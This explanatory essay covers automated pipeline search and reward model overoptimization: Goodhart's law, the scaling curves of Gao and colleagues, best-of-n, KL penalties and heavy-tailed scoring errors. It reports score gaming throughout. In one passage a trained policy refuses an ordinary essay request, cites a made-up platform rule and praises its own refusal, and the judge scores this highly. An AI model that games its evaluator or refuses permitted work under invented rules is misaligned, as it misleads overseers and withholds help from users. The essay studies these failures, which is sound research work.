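# Stopping automated pipeline search before proxy scores part from true quality

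## Pipeline search and the score it raises

An AI pipeline is a system made up of language models, the prompts that instruct them, tools they can call, rules that route work between the parts, and the code that connects them. Pipeline search, also known as outer optimization, tunes such a system automatically. A program changes something in the pipeline, runs the changed version on a set of tasks, scores the output, keeps the versions that score best, and repeats. It is called "outer" because the loop runs outside the models, whose weights usually stay fixed.

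The score is a proxy for how well the pipeline does what its owners want. The score and this true quality can rise together for a long time and then diverge, so whoever runs the search has to choose when to stop it.

### One loop, step by step

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a prompt optimizer simple enough to follow by hand. One of the pipelines they tuned answers questions that need facts from more than one document. It searches once, summarizes what it found, then writes a second query to look for what is missing. The prompt for that second query started as a single line. GEPA divides its example tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, puts the untouched pipeline into a pool as the first candidate, and then works in rounds:

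1. Pick a candidate from the pool. GEPA favours those with the top score on many individual validation tasks, so a version that is best only at a few odd ones still gets an occasional turn.
2. Run it on a small batch from the feedback set and record the prompts, reasoning, tool calls and scores, plus any text the scorer returns, such as a compiler error.
3. Give that record to a language model, which rewrites one of the prompts.
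4. Run the changed pipeline on the same batch. If it scores no better, discard it. If it does, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.
5. When the budget of runs is gone, return the candidate with the highest average validation score.

The one-line prompt grew into a page of advice, including a tip to search for the whole region when a question asks about its population, even if the first document only covered one parish. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs. The search ends when the budget runs out, with no check on whether further rounds still help.

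Newer systems change far more than prompts. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) searches over the harness, the code that determines what a model stores, retrieves and receives as input. A coding agent proposes new harnesses with access to the source code, scores and logs of every earlier candidate, and a typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. On text classification, the result beat a leading hand-designed system by 7.7 points. *StarHarness* (2026) lets the search change nearly everything around the model, including tool definitions, subagents and the logic that ends a task. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed loop with a single agent that has tools for testing and editing and chooses what to try, when to go back and when to stop exploring. The agent also picks the final prompt by reviewing the whole history of the run, so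 it may choose one that did not score highest on validation. This method raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a software engineering benchmark, from 35.6 to 53.3, while GEPA reached 42.2 with the same number of calls to that model.

Pipeline search takes few enough resources to leave running overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, did this with autoresearch, a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to the report, the loop had run 37 experiments by morning and produced a 19% gain.

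### Bounded parts, unbounded pressure

A pipeline is an assembly of narrow parts, and one influential view is that such assemblies are a comparatively safe way to build powerful AI. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general AI capability could take the form of a large collection of services, with no need for a single agent with its own goals. A service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Drexler gives the example of a translation system, which has no reason to plan beyond the document in front of it, even if it has superhuman knowledge of the world.

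Drexler also acknowledged that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, because no clear line separates rational goal pursuit from "reactive behaviors shaped by blind evolution". Outer optimization is roughly this kind of evolution, since it applies variation and selection to the whole assembly.

In a hypothetical pipeline, a retriever, a writer and a fact-checker produce answers, and a judge model with a slight bias towards confident prose scores them. The search tries a writer prompt without hedges and keeps it because the score rises. It keeps a laxer fact-checker, which strikes out fewer bold claims, for the same reason. Each part still does its own job, and none contains a model of the judge. Yet the pipeline as a whole now produces what the judge rewards, and if somebody reversed the judge's bias and ran the search again, the pipeline would change to match. In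 that sense the pipeline behaves as an optimizer of the score, although no part is one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the general point that keeping the high scorers is enough to concentrate a system on the scorer's mistakes. This happened in one production system, where a new prompt adopted vocabulary the judge rewarded but found defects no more precisely than before.

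The argument for halting the search does not depend on the stronger claim that a tuned pipeline would plan, while running, to raise its score. Selection on outcomes could produce something like that, and Drexler calls unintended agent behaviour a real concern.

Drexler also makes a serious counterargument that more optimization could mean less risk, because strong optimization narrows what a system can do. A race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, and a text translator optimized for efficiency will lose any ability to plan routes. But this argument requires an objective that is bounded in space, time and scope, and that penalizes the system for using resources and causing unwanted effects. The mean task score that *StarHarness* maximizes includes no such penalty. Optimization constrains a pipeline to whatever the score measures, so I think the benefit depends mainly on how good a measure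 the score is.

### Halting the search

If the optimization pressure comes from searching, one remedy is to search less. The proxy score is the measured number that the search tries to raise. True quality is what the people running the search want, which the proxy score only approximates. Optimization pressure is how much the search has optimized the proxy score, measured by candidates tried, steps taken or distance from the starting system. The turning point is the amount of optimization at which true quality is highest. Overoptimization occurs past that point, when the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls.

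Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces this worry to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is not quantitative, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the rise and fall in quality for language models.

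### Luck, overfitting and a wrong score

A search can report progress that is not there for three different reasons, and people often run them together.

Selection noise is the part of a candidate's measured advantage that comes from luck. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops that rewrite a model's instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. Comparing two versions on n tasks gives an error of about √(v/n), where v is the variance of the difference on a single task. In their runs, v was roughly 0.03 to 0.2, so the error was 4 to 11 points with 16 tasks and 1 to 3 points with 256. Because of this error, the candidate that scores best out of several tends to be a lucky one.

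In their model, the average overstatement on fresh tasks is (1 − h²) × σ × κ. σ is the spread of the measured gains within a round, h² is the share of that variance that is real, and κ is the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per candidate, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 6, then σ is 6.7 and h² is 0.2. The winner of four candidates looks 6.9 points better than the average candidate but is really 1.4 points better. The winner of sixteen looks 11.9 points better but is really 2.4 points better.

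Reusing the same tasks every round causes overfitting, because selection favours versions that happen to suit those tasks. When Hu and Tang ran loops with 16 tasks, the measured gain from changes accepted in the first round exceeded the true gain by 9.1 points on average. After 11 to 20 rounds on the same tasks, the gap was 13.6 points, even though the model that wrote the changes got its examples of failure from a separate pool. With 256 tasks, the gaps were 0.1 and 1.7 points.

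They found the same thing in GEPA. On TREC, a question classification benchmark, the gain was 38.8 points on 16 validation tasks but 19.2 on 600 held-out tasks that the search never used. With 256 validation tasks, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points. The held-out gain stayed near 19 points whatever the size of the validation set, so the extra tasks made the validation estimate more accurate but did not make the pipeline much better. In the simpler loops, more tasks did lead to better instructions on TREC, but not on grade-school mathematics.

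Overoptimization is a fault in what the score measures. In overfitting, as Lambert puts the difference, both numbers measure the same task on different data. In overoptimization the system really does get better at the proxy, on new data too, and the proxy is not the goal. One can write the whole error as a sum:

measured score − true quality = (measured score − average proxy score over all such tasks) + (average proxy score over all such tasks − true quality)

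Selection noise and overfitting are in the first bracket, which shrinks as the task set grows, so adding tasks of the same kind reduces both. It does not reduce overoptimization, which is in the second bracket and does not depend on the number of tasks. Hu and Tang scored held-out tasks by the same rules as the others, so their gap could not have shown overoptimization.

A large second bracket does not prove harm. Wahi gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount on every output. It still ranks all candidates correctly, so selecting on it does no damage. Selection does damage when the errors are largest on the candidates that the search tends to select.

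### How far a search has gone

Locating a turning point requires a measure of optimization pressure. The usual one is KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To calculate it, one finds how many times likelier each of the new system's outputs is than it was under the old system, then averages the logarithms of those ratios. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022) shows that if one samples until an output falls in a chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the chance that a single sample falls there. Sampling until an output is in the top 1% therefore gives a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats.

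Best-of-n is the simplest way to apply such pressure: draw n candidates and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The standard formula for its distance from the starting system is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The growth is slow, and OpenAI puts the number of draws needed to reach 10 nats at around 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, because that is its value when the better output always wins, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when every output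 is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one.

Nats are harder to apply to pipelines. If the 60 harnesses of a typical *Meta-Harness* run were independent draws from one source, the search would be best-of-60 sampling, which shifts the distribution over harnesses by at most 3.1 nats. But each proposal builds on the record of earlier ones, so the source changes during the search and the bound no longer holds. The size of an edit is not much help as a measure either. Wahi points out that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially, while a long addition can change little.

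### Why ordinary early stopping does not carry over

Machine learning engineers have long had a rule that works for deciding when to stop training. They train a network on one set of examples and periodically compute its loss, a measure of error, on a validation set that is not used for training. While the training loss keeps falling, the validation loss falls, flattens and then rises as the network begins to memorize its training examples. When the validation loss has not improved for some number of checks, the engineers stop and go back to the best saved version. They can trust the validation loss because it measures, with some noise, the loss on new data, which is what they want to reduce.

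In pipeline search, the same rule catches little besides overfitting. *StarHarness* carefully separates search tasks, which its proposer can inspect, from selection tasks, which it cannot, and keeps a third set for the final evaluation. But all three sets use the same kind of task score, so an exploit (a candidate that scores high because of a flaw in the scoring) that works on any task would raise the scores on all three.

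Engineers can sometimes check the proxy score against a second, partly independent score. Lambert describes an experiment that split a set of human preference judgements in half and trained a reward model, which predicts what people prefer, on each half. Optimizing against one model stopped raising the score from the other after about 150,000 training samples. Such a check exposes the quirks of a single reward model, but it would miss a bias that runs through all the human judgements, because both halves would contain it. Ideally, engineers would measure true quality at every step of the search, but even a few measurements take expert review or long use in practice. If they could easily measure it at every step, they would optimize it directly instead of using a proxy.

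## The measured curve of gain and loss

Plotting true quality against optimization pressure takes many quality measurements. To get them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, taken from an earlier OpenAI project, as true quality. They used this gold reward model to score pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, which gave 100,000 comparisons without human labelling. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 to check how well each proxy had learned.

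Next they optimized a policy, the language model that writes the answers, against each proxy. They did this using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. At each stage they scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model. They set the average score of the unoptimized policy to zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a gold gain of 1 means the average answer improved by one standard deviation.

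The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

This smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. Most people would still prefer the sponge, so the gold model is only a stand-in for true quality.

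### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n, the gold gain R followed

R = d(a − b d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a determines the early rise, and b determines how quickly losses accumulate. Both vary between proxies. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy trained only on examples where the longer answer won will keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length stops helping.

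They found these formulas by trying several shapes rather than deriving them, so the best evidence for them is a prediction. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had only seen data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. Then they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new gold scores followed the formula. They tested the reinforcement learning formula less strictly, by fitting it to the early part of runs they already had and extrapolating to the rest. Its slope is also infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training. They tried a version with a finite slope there and no extra coefficient, but it extrapolated substantially worse.

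### Where the curve turns

The turning point is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, which gives

best d = a/(2b), peak gain = a²/(4b)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, which gives

best d = exp(a/b − 1), peak gain = b × best d

(One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.)

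With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25 (not taken from the paper), the best-of-n gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats. Reaching 4 nats takes about 147 draws.

| Draws (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

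Stopping at half the best distance keeps 75% of the peak gain, and going to twice the best distance loses all of it. These proportions hold for any a and b, because at x times the best distance the gain is x(2 − x) times the peak. So if the turning point is uncertain, it is safer to stop early than late. With best-of-n, though, the gain is not very sensitive to the number of draws in practice, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In this example, 6 draws already give about three quarters of the peak gain, and going too far, to 1,000 draws, loses only 5% of it.

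Reinforcement learning increases the distance d much faster. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. At x times the best distance, the formula gives x(1 − log x) times the peak gain. Stopping at half the ideal number of steps would therefore keep about 85% of the peak gain, stopping at twice that number would keep 61%, and stopping at 2.7 times would leave no gain.

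Setting a stopping point from estimates of a and b carries the same asymmetry. In best-of-n, estimating b at half its true value doubles the stopping distance and loses the whole gain, while estimating it at twice its true value loses a quarter of the gain. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to these errors because its best stopping distance depends exponentially on a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best d is about 20. If b is estimated at 0.2, only 20% too low, the calculated stopping point is about d = 55, where the true gain is zero.

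### What moves the turning point

A larger proxy reward model moves the peak outwards. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of the coefficient a worked for proxies of every size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. In the example above, a small drop in b, from 0.25 to 0.2, would raise the best distance from 20 to 55 and more than double the peak gain. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and b again fell.

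Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as much new data improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how a and b depend on the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed a law for the gain that a given number of comparisons can support.

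A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too, although one might expect the more capable model to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

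Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their mix of size and data, and found weak evidence for it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found evidence that accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough to predict how much optimization different kinds of judge can take. They trained policies to write stories, with language model judges picking the better of two drafts and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained by the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating. With a judge and policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained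 by the verdict-only judge peaked at a gold rating of 961 on an Elo scale, as used in chess. The one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and was down to 501 by step 460. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the written reasoning may not be the cause.

Retraining the proxy along the way should also move the turning point. The idea is to stop partway, collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new answers, train a new proxy and carry on. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of k such rounds, assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up:

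R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Under this formula, the turning point is k times as far away and the peak k times as high. The researchers did not run the experiment and expected the formula to fail if k was too large. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea in simulation, again with a gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

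### Penalties, and the trouble with counting in nats

Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to penalize the policy for moving away from where it started. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without this penalty and then varied it. With a larger penalty, the policy settled at a smaller KL, but its gold score at any given KL was no better than without one. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Choosing its size therefore means choosing a stopping point, which requires knowing where the gold score starts to fall.

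The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be sensitive to training settings. With more recent models, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that adding a penalty did not prevent the gold score from falling.

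KL gave consistent curves within each optimization method but not across the two. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gain, and also far more before losses began. With a = 1 and b = 0.25 in both formulas, the turning point is at 4 nats for best-of-n and about 400 for reinforcement learning. A safe number of nats for one method is therefore a poor guide for another. Gao and colleagues give two reasons why KL cannot be a universal measure. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without affecting either score, and a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

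The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score for the same early gain in the gold score, but it eventually reached a higher peak.

### Why the proxy score cannot supply a and b

Anyone who knows a and b can calculate when to stop. But Gao and colleagues obtained them by fitting the formulas to gold scores, which someone running a real search does not have. Fitting the same formulas to the proxy scores gave much lower values of b, so a turning point calculated from them would be much too late. These fits were poor even for the proxy scores themselves, and underestimated how much further those scores would rise.

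Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show mathematically why true scores are necessary, at least for gentle optimization. They model the search as a gradual shift of probability towards items with high proxy scores. For small distances, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately A d + B d², which is the best-of-n formula with a = A and b = −B. The first coefficient is

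A = √2 × (covariance of true quality and proxy score) / (standard deviation of proxy score)

and every term of B contains true quality as well. Proxy scores alone, in any number, determine neither.

A modest number of human ratings can be enough to estimate both A and B. Choi and colleagues took existing datasets in which several people had rated each item, estimated A and B on 30% of the items, and predicted the gain on the rest. Their predictions were better than those that used A alone or assumed no gain. When they actually trained a model, the gain was about half what their idealized shift would give at the same KL.

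Their predictions stop at 0.1 nats, however, and they do not forecast a downturn. Extrapolating from so little optimization would be difficult. In the worked example, the term with a adds 0.316 to the gain at 0.1 nats, and the term with b subtracts only 0.025. A small error in measuring the gain would therefore make the estimate of b, which determines where the curve turns, unreliable.

### The same curve without a reward model

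Direct alignment methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Since there is no separate proxy for the policy to exploit, one might expect overoptimization to disappear.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality rose and then fell as models moved further from their starting points. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method, they tried seven settings of how tightly training held the model to its starting point. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. With loose settings,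 quality was often best after only a quarter of the data. The model had not yet trained on any comparison twice by then, so repetition of the training examples cannot explain the decline.

The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Policy size had only a weak effect in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but in a direct method the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is in effect a larger proxy too.

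Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to comparison data that don't fully determine how the model should distribute probability among answers. Suppose there are three possible answers and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one in which the first answer beats the second and one in which it loses. The training objective then only requires the model to treat the first two alike. The model can meet it equally well by giving each half the probability, or by giving both almost none and nearly all of it to the third answer, which nobody has rated. Real comparison data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can move probability to unrated ones without worsening the objective.

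The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. Their data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't show which formula is right, and the two formulas have quite different tails. The usual training statistics did not help locate the peak. For DPO and SLiC, how well a model predicted the human preferences had little or no correlation with how good its summaries were.

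*RePO* (2025) finds the same pattern in a method that does not use a starting model for comparison, so there is no KL to calculate. The paper instead uses the average margin by which the model favours preferred answers during training. Quality, again judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as this margin grew, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted the curve accurately.

### Newer models, and one exception

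Liu and colleagues repeated the original design with current models. As the gold standard, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores and used each judge to train three policies. When the judges scored answers without reasoning, most policies eventually received the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while the gold score first rose and then fell steeply. Larger judges generally raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, as in 2022, but none prevented it.

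In robotics, a simulator can provide the true score exactly. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one to test best-of-n on robot control. A robot policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions at a time, and a simulator with deliberate errors predicted their results and chose among them. In one group of human-interaction tasks, the share of runs that finished safely fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, a difference of six runs out of 50. The researchers picked out this group because it showed the effect. Over all 60 tasks, safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for an error-free simulator, so the errors removed about half of the possible improvement. A search that tracks only the average can therefore miss tasks on which adding candidates has begun to lower true quality.

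The clearest exception to the curve is in the second half of Liu and colleagues' study. They trained judges to reason before scoring, using the gold model's own reasoning as examples. The gold score of policies trained against these judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, instead of falling. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same pattern throughout. The policy refused the request, cited a made-up rule that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. Asked for an essay on habits for success, it replied that platform policy did not allow it to write essays. The gold model gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern.

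The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which scored the creative writing part of the public benchmark Arena-Hard. This small policy got 89.6% there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Judges that had learned to reason without the gold model's examples produced the ordinary rise and fall, although the 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the gold model almost as often (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Teaching a judge to reason like the gold model thus seems to have passed on the gold model's flaws, which the policy then found. A rule that stopped training when the gold score fell would have let this run continue, because the gold score was still rising.

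## When a turning point exists, and why the proxy score cannot reveal it

An imperfect proxy does not have to produce a turning point. Suppose a candidate's proxy score is U = X + Z, where X is its true quality and Z is the scoring error. If X and Z are independent and both follow normal distributions, the expected true quality of a candidate with proxy score u is

E[X | U = u] = E[X] + (u − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

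The fraction at the end is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means higher expected true quality. When the two variances are equal, expected true quality rises by half as much as the proxy score. With both means at 0 and both variances at 1, the best of 10 candidates has an expected proxy score of 2.18 and an expected true quality of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The proxy score overstates the search's success by a factor of two, but the only benefit of stopping early would be saving computing time.

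The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires a different kind of error. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general condition for best-of-n. If all possible candidates are ranked by proxy score and their average true quality is plotted at each rank, the curve of true quality against n cannot have more turning points than that plot. Quality can therefore fall as n grows only if some higher-scoring candidates are worse on average than those ranked below them. The top of the ranking matters most because, with 64 draws, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of candidates. A fault confined to that 1% can decide the result while hardly affecting the proxy's average accuracy.

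### Errors with heavy tails

A very high score can come from high quality or from a large error, and the shape of the error distribution determines which is more likely. Suppose a search keeps only candidates that score above 10. A candidate with a true quality of 1 needs an error above 9 to pass, and a candidate with a true quality of 0 needs an error above 10. If the errors are standard normal, the better candidate is about 15,000 times as likely to pass. If they are exponential with a mean of 1, it is 2.7 times as likely, and this ratio stays the same however high the threshold is. If they follow a power law in which the chance of an error above z is 1/z³, the ratio falls toward 1 as the threshold rises, from 1.37 at a threshold of 10 to 1.03 at 100.

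Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are independent of true quality and true quality has an upper limit, the effect of more search depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, true quality approaches its maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, it levels off above its starting average. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to that average, so there must be a turning point if any amount of search improves true quality.

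El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same pattern when they kept only the top-scoring share of candidates. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. With true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, exponential errors gave the weak form and power-law errors the strong one. Their results for power-law errors suggest keeping at least the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true quality. That means at least the top 48% at a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is a rough guide for small errors, but it shows that even a high correlation may give little protection.

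For log-normal errors, their numerical calculations produced a curve that rose, fell and then rose again above its first peak. They could not prove this result, and it may not hold for smaller errors. If the result is right, a rule that halts at the first decline would sometimes stop at the lower of two peaks.

Heavy tails also reduce the effect of the KL penalty that developers use to keep a trained policy near its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by very rarely producing outputs with enormous scores. Under the power law above, outputs that score over a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising this to 1 in 10,000 adds at least 100 to the average score, with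 a KL divergence of about 0.003 nats. Such a small change barely affects average true quality if true quality has light tails. If instead the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed with no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

The first result shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Best-of-n is also less exposed to such policies, because a limited number of draws reach only so far into the tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers scores whose tails may be heavy but still thin out faster than any power law. For such scores, the gain in score from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n.

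Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. An algorithm that searched for high-scoring text found some, but the language model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. If OpenAI's reward models were similar, heavy tails cannot explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the errors were not independent of quality.

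### Errors that depend on quality

Errors can be perfectly ordinary at every level of quality and still mislead a search. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true quality is standard normal. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad candidates but adds normal noise with a variance of 4 for those between −1 and 1. The noise averages zero at every level and has light tails. Yet almost all extreme scores belong to the mediocre candidates, because only they get noise, so expected true quality ends at 1 and does not grow without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection still favours the better candidates within that range.)

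Gui and colleagues prove a general version for true quality that is bounded above and below. If errors are normally distributed but their spread varies with quality, then as the search grows without bound, the winner comes from the quality level with the largest spread. If that level is the lowest, enough search will select the worst candidates. In simulations of this case, true quality fell by up to 1.94 standard deviations from its peak, to below the level of random selection. The proxy's ranking accuracy was 83% in one of the failing cases.

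Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply similar reasoning to questions with right and wrong answers. If right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, accuracy rises at first and then falls. The wrong answers catch up at around

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

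If the means differ by 1, the turning point comes at 23 draws when the standard deviations differ by 0.4, and at 259 draws when they differ by 0.3. Other combinations produce a steady rise, a steady fall, or a fall followed by a rise.

Dependence between true quality and the proxy's error is not always harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied the case where the two are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among candidates with proxy scores above a high threshold m, expected true quality is about m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If true quality varies more than the error, expected true quality keeps rising with m, whatever the covariance. If the error varies more and c is below −a, it falls from the start, so neither case has a turning point.

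Their second example, in which large errors occur mostly on poor candidates, shows that heavier tails are not always worse. As the selection threshold m rises, true quality falls toward its minimum of zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is now the exponent of the error's power law. Doubling the threshold divides true quality by 4 when b = 3, and by 16 when b = 5, which gives a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found a worse case, in which true quality falls without limit even though the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality.

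Actual downturns in best-of-n may be uncommon, at least over short searches. Gui and colleagues examined public sets of 32 answers per question, covering five tasks and 65 combinations of task and reward model, and found few downturns, all in code generation. They also scored 256 answers per mathematics problem. When the reward models were given the question, none produced a clear downturn. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answer, accuracy on the harder problem set peaked at 4 draws and was 6 points lower at 256.

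### One exploit in a hundred

A rare exploit can create a turning point. Suppose a best-of-n search draws from a pool in which 99% of candidates are ordinary. Their true quality and error are each standard normal, so their proxy scores have a variance of 2. The other 1% are exploits with a true quality of −2 and a proxy score of 8.

The chance that n draws include no exploit is 0.99ⁿ. In that case, the winner's expected proxy score is √2 × κ, where κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Half of this is real, so expected true quality is κ/√2. If the draws include an exploit, it almost certainly wins, because an ordinary candidate scores above 8 only about once in 130 million draws. Expected true quality is therefore

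0.99ⁿ × κ/√2 − 2 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

For n = 10, κ is 1.539 and 0.99ⁿ is 0.904, so the expected true quality is 0.904 × 1.088 − 2 × 0.096 = 0.79. The expected proxy score is 0.99ⁿ × √2 × κ + 8 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

| Draws (n) | κ | Chance of an exploit | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.163 | 4.9% | 1.96 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 9.6% | 2.73 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 2.043 | 26.0% | 4.22 | 0.55 |
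| 100 | 2.508 | 63.4% | 6.37 | −0.62 |

The winner's true quality peaks at 11 draws. Beyond about 60 draws, the winner is worse on average than a candidate picked at random, even though the correlation between proxy score and true quality across all candidates is 0.51.

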